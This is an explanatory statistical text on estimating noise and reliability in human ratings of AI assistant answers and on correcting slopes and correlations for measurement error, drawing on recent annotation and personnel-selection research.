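The margins are for 95% confidence and cover only sampling error. The third row needs about 190 values in the tail, taken here as the top 1%, and errors in the data or a poor choice of k would add to its uncertainty. With ten thousand answers, the team would expect 13 of its hundred top-rated answers to be among the hundred best outcomes, but could easily find anywhere from 7 to 19. The top 0.1% would contain ten answers, and the team should expect none or one of them to be among the ten best outcomes. If several hundred answers share the top mark, the team can't use the ratings to pick out a top hundred.

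The average outcome is usually the most useful of these measures for a company that wants its assistant to give better answers. Overlap suits a prize or a shortlist better, where missing the very best item matters even if the chosen one is nearly as good. The tail dependence coefficient is relevant only to selection far stricter than anything in the data, such as choosing one answer in a million, and the company then has to assume a shape for the tails.

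## Collecting repeated ratings and estimating reliability

The calculations so far have assumed a value for the noise variance. To estimate it, the team needs second ratings of the same items, but researchers seldom ask the same person to rate an item twice. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, report whether raters agreed with their own earlier judgments.

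Transient noise can come from three sources. The first user to rate an answer may be lenient with every answer (rater offset). She may dislike bullet points and so rate this answer lower than other users would (taste). Or she may be in a bad mood that day or click the wrong star (occasion). The sources that a second rating exposes depend on who gives it.

### The same rater or a different one

If the same user rates the answer again, her offset and taste come back and only the occasion is new. If someone else rates it, all three are new. Suppose stable approval has variance 1, as in the noise world, and the noise variance of 1 consists of 0.2 for offset, 0.5 for taste and 0.3 for occasion. The table shows how strongly different pairs of ratings then vary together. (These and the other figures for the team's answers are calculated from the model.)

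| Pair of ratings | What they share | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| A rating and itself | Everything | 2.0 |
| Same user, same answer, another day | Answer, offset, taste | 1.7 |
| Different users, same answer | Answer | 1.0 |
| Same user, different answers | Offset | 0.2 |

The team would observe the covariances and find the parts by subtraction. Occasion is 2.0 − 1.7 = 0.3, and taste is 1.7 − 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.5. The covariance between different users, 1.0, is the variance of stable approval. Dividing it by the total variance gives the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between two ratings of the same item by different, randomly chosen raters:

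1.0 / (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.50.

This is the reliability of one rating. A user's two ratings of the same answer correlate at 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. If the team had only asked the original users again, it might have mistaken 0.85 for the reliability. Using Kelley's formula, the team would then estimate the stable approval of the top 1% at 3.20 instead of 1.88, and would blame misalignment for a shortfall caused by noise.

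Asking the same users again is still useful, because no other design separates a user's lasting taste from variation between occasions. *Data Annotation as Measurement* mentions the hope that such retests could distinguish subjective disagreement from random error.

Percentages of agreement can't replace these variances, because raters can often agree by chance. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. Two raters came within one point of each other in 78% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the question. Two people choosing marks at random would come that close 52% of the time, and more often if they favoured the middle of the scale.

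### When taste is not noise

An intraclass correlation of 0.50 is the right figure for an assistant that gives everyone the same answers. One user's dislike of bullet points tells the company little about what other users want. An assistant that serves a single person should learn that person's taste, so taste moves from the noise to the signal. The offset drops out, since it is the same for every answer that person rates, and the reliability becomes

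(1.0 + 0.5) / (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.83.

The team's case is complicated because the user who rated an answer also reports its outcome. If she prefers short answers because she never finishes long ones, her taste partly reflects what helps her, and treating all taste as noise would overcorrect. The team could test whether her taste reflects what helps her by checking whether her ratings predict her outcomes better than other users' ratings do. This test works only if her general cheerfulness doesn't affect both her ratings and her outcome reports.

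It is unclear how much individual taste affects ratings of AI answers. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people who had rated AI answers two years earlier and had them compare models blind. A model fine-tuned on each person's own earlier ratings did only marginally better than one fine-tuned on everyone's. Tastes may differ little or have changed in two years, or the training method may have failed to capture them. The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, but its individual judgments were far less accurate than a baseline set by people's own consistency. Simulated users are therefore a poor source of second ratings, at least with a model as old as GPT-4o.

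### Every rater on every item, or random assignment

In a fully crossed design, every rater rates every item. In the DICES dataset, for example, 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. Because every conversation has the same lenient and strict raters, offsets can't affect the ranking. In the example above, the reliability of a single rating for ranking items rises to 1/1.8, or 0.56. But a crossed design with one rating per person and item still can't separate taste from occasion. It is also impractical for large sets of answers, because no user will rate ten thousand of them.

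With random assignment, a few users picked at random rate each answer. Their offsets add to the noise unless the team subtracts them, which requires a record of who rated what. Without that record, the team can estimate only how much of the variance comes from the answers and how much comes from everything else.

Crowdsourcing projects often collect ratings in batches. In one dataset of social media comments, the same raters judged all 20 comments in a batch. If a batch gets high marks, the comments may be good or the raters may be lenient. Assigning comments to batches at random helps, but one person's 20 ratings still share that person's leniency or severity, so they are not 20 independent pieces of evidence.

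In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when analysts ignore this. They resampled real ratings to simulate comparing a good model with a slightly worse one, which they made by scrambling 30% of the responses. With 5,000 ratings from DICES, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they followed the same raters across conversations. On the social media comments, the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 when they kept the batches together.

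### How long to wait

A user who remembers giving four stars may give four stars again to be consistent. Suppose 30% of users repeat their first rating. The covariance between the same user's ratings on different days rises from 1.70 to 1.79, and the estimated occasion variance falls from 0.30 to 0.21. This estimate is 30% too low, because each day's ratings still contain as much occasion noise as before.

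The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* waited three days before choosing again and could not see their earlier choices. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used a long delay and also reversed the order of the two answers. Without the reversal, someone who always picks the answer on the left would look perfectly consistent.

Waiting too long causes the opposite problem, because people's opinions really do change. When the answer gives advice, the team should ask the same user again within days, before the advice has had time to work or fail. Once she has acted on it and seen the result, her second rating includes information she lacked the first time. In the shopping experiment, for example, ratings fell after customers learned how their purchase had turned out. The team would count such a change as noise when it may be a correction of the stable gap. Users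 who have never seen the answer have nothing to remember, so the team can ask them at any time, as long as they judge it from the same information the first user had.

### Which answers to rate again

A random sample is the obvious choice for estimating reliability over all answers. If the team re-rated only the top hundred, which are the answers it worries about, range restriction alone would lower the correlation between first and second ratings from 0.50 to 0.18 in the noise world, however carefully people rated those answers.

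Selecting answers by their first rating also biases the estimate of the noise variance. In a random sample, half the average squared difference between two ratings of the same answer estimates the noise variance, which is 1 here. In the top 1%, the same calculation gives 2.55, because good luck inflated the first ratings but not the second. Collecting two new ratings of each top answer fixes this. Since neither was used in the selection, half their average squared difference estimates the noise variance for the top answers, which may differ from the average across all answers.

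The best plan is therefore to collect new ratings for both a random sample and the top group. The random sample gives the reliability needed for corrections. The new ratings of the top group show how noisy its ratings are and whether its high approval persists, so they directly test for a remaining gap. If the team can collect only one set, the random sample is more useful for the slopes and curves.

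For ongoing annotation work, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, chosen at random, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. For important datasets, they recommend repeating 20–30% after one to two weeks. They also ask for 15 to 20 repeats per rater to judge individual consistency. That is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank raters, because with 20 repeats, the standard error for a rater who agrees with herself 80% of the time is 9 percentage points.

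### How many ratings per answer

Averaging k independent ratings divides the noise variance by k and leaves the variance of stable approval alone. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average therefore has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With ρ = 0.5, the average of four ratings has a reliability of 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8. The formula assumes that the ratings have independent errors. In the example above, four ratings from one user would raise the reliability only from 0.50 to 0.56, because her offset and taste would affect all four.

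| Reliability of one rating | Average of three | Ratings needed for 0.8 | Ratings needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 9 |

The reliability of an average rating is different from that of a single rater's, though reports sometimes quote it as though it described single raters. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts labelled for emotion in 28 languages, distinguishes agreement between annotators, which doesn't depend on how many there are, from the reliability of the combined label, which tends to rise with their number. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of second-language speaking tests, 80 trained raters filled in a complete matrix of 140 by 80 ratings. A single rater's fluency score had a reliability of 0.37, and the average of all 80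 had about 0.98. Individual raters' correlation with the consensus averaged about 0.6, close to the square root of 0.37, as the theory predicts. The median was 0.73, which suggests that a minority of much worse raters lowered the average.

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawing ability for language models, uses the formula to decide how many ratings to collect. In an existing set of 11,075 human drawings, two people's creativity ratings of a drawing correlated at 0.39, so the median of eight ratings per drawing gives a reliability of 0.84. The target for the benchmark's own drawings is a reliability of at least 0.75. This takes 3(1 − ρ)/ρ ratings per drawing, rounded up, where ρ is the correlation between two people's ratings. If ρ is 0.39, that is five ratings. *PainterBench* estimates ρ from a pilot with 30 drawings and caps the number of ratings per drawing at 25. Thirty drawings is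 a small sample for estimating ρ, since with two ratings of each, a correlation of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.14.

The formula is easy to get wrong. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words, sensibly recommends starting with 12 raters and then calculating how many more are needed. In its example, 12 raters give a reliability of 0.6 and the target is 0.8. The guide multiplies the number of raters by 1.6 to get about 20, but the correct multiple is 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.2) = 2.67, which gives 32 raters. With 20 raters, reliability would be only 0.71.

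Adding raters doesn't always make the average rating reliable. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), ten native-speaking linguists judged how natural 400 machine-written sentences in Kanuri sounded. For sentences from Claude 3.5, averaging six linguists' ratings was enough to reach a reliability of 0.5, which implies a reliability of only 0.14 for one linguist. For sentences from two OpenAI models, reliability stayed below 0.5 even with every linguist included. The researchers attribute this to disagreement among the linguists. But reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the sentences, so it would also be low if the sentences were all about equally natural.

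The usual practice of collecting three to five ratings per item has no special justification, and recent work gives no single number to replace it. Pandita and colleagues summarise earlier advice to collect more than ten. In their own simulations with DICES, the cheapest designs that detected the worse model used 40 to 100 ratings per conversation. For the comments in batches, they used 1 to 40 ratings per comment, depending on the measure of performance. Measures that compare the whole spread of opinion mostly needed more ratings per item than those that compare only the most popular label.

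They wanted to tell two models apart, but the team wants to know how noisy the ratings are, so it should spread its budget over many answers with two ratings each. With 1,000 pairs and normal noise, the estimated noise variance has a standard error of about 4%. If a few users are careless, the standard error is several times larger, so the team also has to check how the noise is distributed.

### Spotting rare large errors

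The differences between two ratings of the same answer contain only noise, so they can also show whether the noise has heavy tails. A standard measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few deviations are very large.

The careless users from before give 3% of ratings, and their noise has a standard deviation of 4, while everyone else's has a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise overall then has variance 0.97 × 0.25 + 0.03 × 16 = 0.72, and its average fourth power is 3 × (0.97 × 0.25² + 0.03 × 16²) = 23.2. Its kurtosis is 23.2/0.72², or about 44. The difference between two independent errors has half as much kurtosis in excess of 3, so its kurtosis is about 24.

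With 1,000 pairs, a kurtosis of 24 is easy to detect, because normal noise would give 3 with a standard error of about 0.15. A few extreme differences determine the kurtosis, so the team should also count them. In the careless case, about 14 of the 1,000 differences would exceed four standard deviations, while normal noise would have only a 6% chance of producing even one. The standard error of the estimated noise variance would also be 15%, compared with 4% with normal noise.

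Several kinds of noise escape this check:

- Lenient raters barely register. If one rater in ten adds 2 points to everything, as in the earlier example, the differences between two raters have a kurtosis of only 3.9. Comparing each rater's average is a much better way to find them.
- Errors that go mostly in one direction look symmetrical after subtraction. If misclicks nearly always land on five stars, the differences won't show it, because the misclick is as likely to be in the first rating as in the second.
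- A short scale hides large errors. On a five-star scale no difference can exceed 4, however careless the user was.

Items with an obvious correct rating can catch some of these. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical answers, which anyone paying attention should have rated as completely similar. The team could use an answer that merely repeats the question for the same purpose.

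The team should also check whether the noise grows with the rating level. This check needs three ratings of each answer, because if the team plotted the difference between two ratings against one of them, luck in that rating would affect both axes. The team groups answers by the first rating and, within each group, estimates the noise variance as half the average squared difference between the other two. If the estimate is 0.5 for answers with a first rating near 0 and 2 for those near 3, a single reliability won't describe the data. A fall in the estimate at the highest ratings may only mean that many users gave the top mark.

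*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people were less consistent about slight preferences and tested models only on strong ones. Excluding the slight preferences gives cleaner data, but a reliability estimate calculated from the remaining pairs would not apply to the full set.

### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing collections of human judgments. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Neither dataset included planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a text-similarity measure to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the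 scores differed by at least 15 points.

By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. In one extreme case, a person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply, a greeting and offer of help in response to "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people who rate inconsistently often have no opinion for a rating to measure.

The greeting is persuasive, but the percentages don't measure transient noise. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt is more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should give them different scores. In the other three pairs, which ask for the same thing in different words, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Even some of these differences would recur with new raters. Two versions of a request for help overriding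 a reactor's safety systems averaged 79.6 and 64.7, and new raters would probably also find the first wording more alarming.

In PRISM, all but one of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. Where the answers differed, people may have liked one better. Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the set to 44 pairs with the same prompt, answer and model. The scores within these pairs differed by 35 points on average.

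These 44 pairs can't be used to estimate the noise variance, because they were included only if their scores differed by at least 15 points. If the noise in each score were normal with a standard deviation of 10 points, 29% of exact repeats would differ by 15 or more, and someone who saw only those would estimate a standard deviation of 16. The paper doesn't report how many exact repeats got similar scores, and its appendix states that, because of this selection, the set can't be used to estimate how common such responses are.

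Some of the repeats may come from the same occasion. After the opening turn, PRISM showed people two answers from the same model side by side, and two answers to a short greeting could easily be identical. The whole task took 70 minutes on average. A person who gives identical texts different scores on one screen is using the slider loosely, but we can't tell much from this about whether their opinion would hold for a week.

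The PRISM figures also conflict. The paper gives an average difference of 23.7 points over all candidate pairs. If only 19.9% of the pairs differ by 15 or more, that 19.9% would have to differ by about 59 points on average, even if every other pair differed by almost 15. The paper's appendix, using the same similarity threshold, lists 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. That percentage fits the 23.7-point average much better, and it also fits the paper's figure for the median person, who was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. The main table probably combines figures from two different sets.

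The larger set may also pair ratings of different answers. Each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations opened with up to four models answering the same prompt, which gives up to about 48,000 pairs of ratings with identical prompts. If the 43,933 pairs mainly come from these openings, most of the "inconsistency" is people preferring one answer to another, which is what the dataset was meant to record.

The most important result for measurement error is that less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave lower harm ratings. A rater's inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their average harm rating, and the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points lower on average. Classical errors average zero whatever their size, so noisier raters should give the same average as everyone else, with more scatter. If inconsistency here reflects noise, the classical assumption fails, and adding more such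 raters would lower the average rather than make it more precise.

But this measure of inconsistency also uses ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. It is the variance of a person's ratings across prompts about one type of harm, divided by the variance expected for random groups of that person's ratings. Someone who rates nearly every prompt about self-harm close to 100 will have a low score, so the limit at the top of the scale may account for part of the correlation. Strict raters may also apply a simpler rule. The team could check this with the repeated ratings in its own data, by comparing each user's average rating with the variance of the differences between their first and second ratings.

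Until it has done so, it shouldn't routinely discard inconsistent raters. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

### Errors that raters share

Repeated ratings remove noise only if their errors are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes one way they might not be. People who label data for AI companies may work long hours under stress, sometimes with disturbing material, and the strain could change what they prefer, perhaps leading them to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and proposes a way to audit it, but reports no measurements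 of such a shift.

If a fraction f of judgments come from people in an altered state, and that state changes their chance of choosing a given answer by δ, the overall chance of that answer shifts by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the shift is 3 percentage points. Hiring more raters doesn't change the shift, and it behaves like a stable gap for as long as the working conditions last.

Raters who share conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If the judgments of n raters in a group correlate at ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The value of 0.1 is an illustration, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say nobody has directly measured the correlation among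 people who do this work.

Checking for shared states requires timestamps and, ideally, rater identities. Signs would include preferences that drift during a session, changes that appear in many raters at once, and drift that follows a run of distressing prompts. Shared states are a less likely explanation if the drift disappears after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions.

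Errors shared by both ratings also inflate the reliability estimate. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and 0.2 of it comes from the week in which users rated an answer, perhaps because an outage had annoyed everyone. If both ratings of each answer come from the same week, they share that error, so their covariance is 1.2 instead of 1.0 and the estimated reliability is 0.60 instead of 0.50. The team can avoid this by drawing the second rater from a different group of users and collecting the second rating in a different week.

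## Correcting slopes and correlations

Once the team has estimated the reliability of its ratings, it can estimate how closely stable approval follows benefit. The standard correction for correlations goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(rating reliability × outcome reliability).

A correlation is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. Classical errors don't change the covariance on average, but they make both standard deviations too large. Multiplying each standard deviation by the square root of that measure's reliability removes the excess.

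Suppose ratings and outcomes correlate at 0.50, the fitted slope is 0.5, and the outcomes have a reliability of 0.5. The corrected values then depend on the reliability of the ratings. (The figures for the team's answers again come from the model.)

| Rating reliability | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Corrected slope | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The three columns show the noise world, the half-and-half world and the misalignment world. The observed correlation and slope are the same in all three, so only the reliability estimate distinguishes them.

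The corrected slope is the fitted slope divided by the rating reliability. Correcting the correlation also requires the outcome reliability, so the slope is safer to correct, provided ratings and outcomes are on a common scale.

Correcting a correlation doesn't make the ratings better. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* lists this among several cautions from a 1996 paper by Paul Muchinsky. If the team ranks answers by one rating each, it should correct only for error in the outcome, which gives 0.50/√0.5 = 0.71. The fully corrected correlation is what the team could achieve with unlimited ratings.

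### Uncertain reliabilities and correlations above 1

Schmidt and Hunter (1999) point out that Spearman's formula is exact for a whole population, but in a sample all three of its inputs contain sampling error. The usual confidence interval allows for error in the observed correlation and treats the reliabilities as exact. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, derives an interval that allows for all three. If a, b and c are the standard errors of the correlation and the two reliabilities, each as a fraction of its estimate, then the corrected correlation has a relative standard error of about

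√(a² + b²/4 + c²/4).

In the noise world, the observed correlation over ten thousand answers has a relative standard error of 1.5%. If the team treated both reliabilities as exact, it would report a corrected correlation of 1.00 with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 1.03. If each reliability came from 100 pairs of measurements, the interval should run from 0.79 to 1.21, which includes the half-and-half world's 0.82. With 1,000 pairs each, it would run from 0.93 to 1.07. Collecting outcomes for another million answers would barely narrow these last two intervals, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the reliabilities.

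Sometimes the usual interval is nearly right. In Moss's example, self-esteem and perseverance correlated at 0.38 in a sample of 2,544 people. The reliabilities came from samples of 260 and 152 people, and the corrected correlation is 0.53. The usual interval is 0.49 to 0.58, and the new one is 0.47 to 0.59. In simulations, the usual interval failed most often when the correlation came from a large sample and the reliabilities from a small one. Both intervals did worse with heavy-tailed data. In one set of these simulations, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 52% to 82% of the time, and the new one 87% to 92%.

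A corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. This will happen by chance about half the time if the true value is 1, but it can also happen when the true value is well below 1. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated tests of how well people suppress a habitual response, with realistic amounts of noise. The true correlation between two tests was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and 10.1% of them exceeded 1. More elaborate models that separate the noise from real differences between people also gave imprecise estimates. Rouder and colleagues warn that studies with many participants and few trials per person produce high confidence in a badly biased correlation. A team with many answers and only one rating per answer would have the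 same problem.

Schumacker recommends reporting corrected correlations above 1 as 1.0. This does little harm in a single study, but averaging capped values across many studies would give too low a result. The team should also keep the original value because it may reveal a broken assumption. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that errors can inflate a correlation as well as weaken it. In the half-and-half world, suppose the user's cheerfulness is the only source of error in both the rating and the follow-up. The observed correlation is 0.87, and dividing it by the square root of the product of the true reliabilities (0.75 and 0.67) gives 1.22. The correct value is 0.82, but more data would only bring the estimate closer to 1.22.

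If the team has two ratings and two outcome measurements for each answer, it can use all four correlations between a rating and an outcome. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast, takes the geometric mean of the four correlations between its two kinds of measurement and divides it by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Each reliability is estimated by correlating repeated measurements of the same kind.

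### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each rating with the best estimate of the answer's stable approval, then regresses outcomes on these estimates. The team first takes a random sample of answers with two ratings from different users and regresses the second rating on the first. The slope in the noise world is 0.5, so a first rating of 4 predicts a second rating of 2. When the team replaces all ten thousand first ratings with such predictions and regresses outcomes on them, the slope becomes 1.

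For a straight line with one rating per answer, this gives the same result as dividing by the reliability, but it is more useful when the analysis includes other variables. For example, to compare answers on the same topic, the team should include topic in both regressions, because a high rating is better evidence of quality in some topics than in others.

Regression calibration is a sensible default when only some answers have a second rating. It requires classical errors, a re-rated sample that represents the rest, and an outcome that rises in a straight line with stable approval, though it often works approximately for yes-or-no outcomes. Ordinary software understates the uncertainty because it treats the predictions as observed data. To avoid this, the team can resample its answers many times and repeat both steps each time.

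### The second rating as an instrument

Economists use the term "instrument" for a variable that moves with the one they care about but doesn't share its errors. A second rating of the same answer can serve as an instrument for the first:

corrected slope = Cov(Y, R₂) / Cov(R₁, R₂).

Here R₁ and R₂ are the two ratings. The noise in R₂ is unrelated to benefit, so the numerator equals the covariance of benefit with stable approval. The two ratings share only stable approval, so the denominator equals its variance. The ratio is therefore the slope of benefit on stable approval. This slope is 1/1 = 1 in the noise world, 1/1.5 = 0.67 in the half-and-half world, and 1/2 = 0.5 in the misalignment world.

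If the relation between approval and benefit is a straight line, the team can use a second user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down to correct the slope for the first user's star rating. The two ratings can have different scales and different amounts of noise, and the team doesn't need a separate reliability estimate.

The second rating can also remove the effect of the original user's mood. In the cheerfulness example, that mood affects both R₁ and Y but not R₂, which comes from someone else, so the formula gives the correct slope of 0.67. If the team swaps the two ratings and calculates Cov(Y, R₁) / Cov(R₁, R₂), it gets 1.00, as it would with regression calibration. A clear difference between the two results suggests that the rating and the outcome share an error.

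With 1,000 re-rated answers in the noise world, the corrected slope has a standard error of about 0.06, about the same as with regression calibration. The instrument becomes unreliable when the ratings are very noisy, because the denominator can be close to zero. If one rating had a reliability of 0.1, the denominator would have a standard error of about a third of its value.

The choice of instrument is critical if the team re-rates only the top 1% by first rating. In the noise world, using the second rating as the instrument for the first gives a slope of 5.7 instead of 1, because selection narrows the range of first ratings and so shrinks the denominator. Using the first rating as the instrument for the second still gives 1, but with a hundred answers the standard error is 0.64. This is another reason to re-rate a random sample. The instrument method is the right choice when the same person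 supplies the first rating and the outcome.

### Simulation-extrapolation

Simulation-extrapolation measures the damage done by noise by adding more of it. The team simulates extra noise, adds it to the ratings and fits the slope again. It repeats this many times for each amount of extra noise and averages the results. In the noise world, where the ratings start with a noise variance of 1, it would find these slopes:

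| Total noise variance | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average slope | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The team then fits a curve to these slopes and extends it back to a noise variance of zero. The correct curve, 1/(1 + noise variance), gives a slope of 1. A straight line through the five points gives 0.60, and a quadratic, which is a common choice, gives 0.75. Either of these would lead the team to conclude wrongly that approval and benefit diverge. If the team averages four ratings per answer, the quadratic gives 0.97, because it extends less far beyond the data.

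This method needs a good estimate of the noise variance, and the simulated noise must resemble the real noise. For a simple slope, it has no advantage over the two previous methods. It is worth using for a statistic that has no convenient correction formula, such as the share of top-rated answers with outcomes above some cut-off. Even then, the team should extrapolate with several curves and distrust the result if the curves give different answers.

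### Shrinking each score by its own reliability

The previous three methods correct a relationship across many answers. The team can estimate a single answer's stable approval with Kelley's formula, using the reliability that the Spearman-Brown formula gives for that answer's number of ratings.

Shrinkage assumes that the answers come from a common population with roughly normal values and noise. It is the right choice for deciding which answers to trust, or for predicting how new users will rate a chosen group of answers, but it doesn't correct a correlation. If every answer has the same reliability, shrinkage multiplies all the ratings by the same number, so a correlation of 0.50 stays at 0.50. The shrunken ratings also vary less than stable approval does. In the noise world, their variance is 0.5, while the variance of stable approval is 1.

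The team should shrink only the ratings before it fits the slope. If it also shrinks the outcomes by their reliability, the slope in the noise world falls from 1 to 0.5, and ratings and outcomes appear to diverge when they don't.

### Winning variants in online experiments

Technology companies face the winner's curse when they test many product changes and launch those with the best results. They know the sampling error of each experiment, so they can shrink each estimate according to its reliability.

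Meta tested shrinkage on 167 experiments that it ran a second time with new participants. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) compares three estimates from the first run with the result of the second. The average absolute error, in thousandths, was 1.280 for the original estimates, 1.121 after ordinary shrinkage (12% lower) and 1.012 after a new "hybrid" method (21% lower). The second run has sampling error too, so even a perfect estimate would have shown some error. An earlier version under the same title (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original 90% intervals already had 92% coverage, so the improvement was in the estimates rather than the intervals.

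Ordinary shrinkage multiplies an estimate by τ/(τ + σ²), where τ is the variance of true effects in past experiments and σ² is the sampling variance of the new one. In Meta's data, it shrank the winning changes' estimates too much because a few changes had unusually large effects. The hybrid method replaces τ with (estimate² + τ)/4. It shrinks estimates below 1.73 standard deviations of the true effects in magnitude more than ordinary shrinkage does, shrinks larger ones less, and leaves the largest almost unchanged.

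The hybrid method is a poor fit for single ratings because it can overestimate the benefit of highly rated answers. In the noise world, an answer rated 4 has an expected benefit of 2.0, but the method gives 3.2. With the 3% of careless users from earlier, an answer rated 5 has an expected benefit of 0.34, but the method gives 4.5. The method suits heavy-tailed true effects and noise that is close to normal. Meta's experiments probably fit, since each averages over about 940 users or groups of users. Single ratings may instead have heavy-tailed noise and true effects that are close to normal.

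Mudd and colleagues also explain when shrinkage is enough to correct for selection. The company needs no further adjustment for having picked the winners if it tests many different changes and its assumptions about their effects are right. It does need further adjustment if it tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the successful runs. So would a team that kept asking for new ratings of a favourite answer and discarded the low ones.

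With only a few candidates, shrinkage is less dependable. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, note that the variance of true effects is then hard to estimate and shrinkage can underrate a candidate that is much better than the rest. They simulated experiments with two versions of a treatment and 20 to 100 participants, and no correction was best in every case. When the versions were equally good, the least biased method was cross-fitting, which picks the winner using one half of the data, estimates its effect using the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. When one version was better by 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate did best.

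Berman and colleagues also distinguish overestimating the winning version from the loss caused by picking the wrong one. To limit that loss, they recommend simply choosing the version with the highest average. Correcting the estimate still matters if a company has to decide whether a launch is worth the cost.

### Overcorrection in personnel selection

Corrections can introduce more error than they remove. Employers judge a hiring test by its validity, the correlation between test scores and later job performance. Researchers usually correct this correlation for error in the performance ratings and for range restriction. They don't correct for error in the test, because employers have to hire on actual scores.

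Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that researchers had corrected too much for range restriction. Some studies test applicants and measure their performance after hiring. Others test current employees, who were usually hired by some other method. Only the first kind normally shows how much hiring narrowed the range of scores, but researchers had applied correction factors from those studies to both kinds.

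In one analysis of 120 European studies of cognitive ability tests, corrections for range restriction and for error in the performance measure raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62. A correction factor of 1.61 came from 20 of the studies, and 78% of all the studies used current employees. According to Sackett and colleagues, range restriction among current employees is usually small. If a firm hired the top 30% of applicants by interview, and interview scores correlated at 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation of test scores would fall by only 10%.

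Their revised figures are considerably lower than those in an influential summary from 1998, which had drawn on such corrections. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the two side by side:

| Selection method | 1998 validity | Revised validity |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
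| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Newer data account for some of the changes. The practical effect is smaller than it looks in the table, because employers often combine methods. Across all combinations of up to five common methods, the average validity fell only from 0.51 to 0.47.

Sackett and colleagues preferred to make no correction when they lacked the information for a sound one, because they thought a small underestimate was better than a large overestimate. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputed their reasons for leaving studies of current employees uncorrected and described settings where range restriction would be substantial. Their reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023), said that they did support corrections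 when researchers had the necessary information, and argued that those settings were uncommon.

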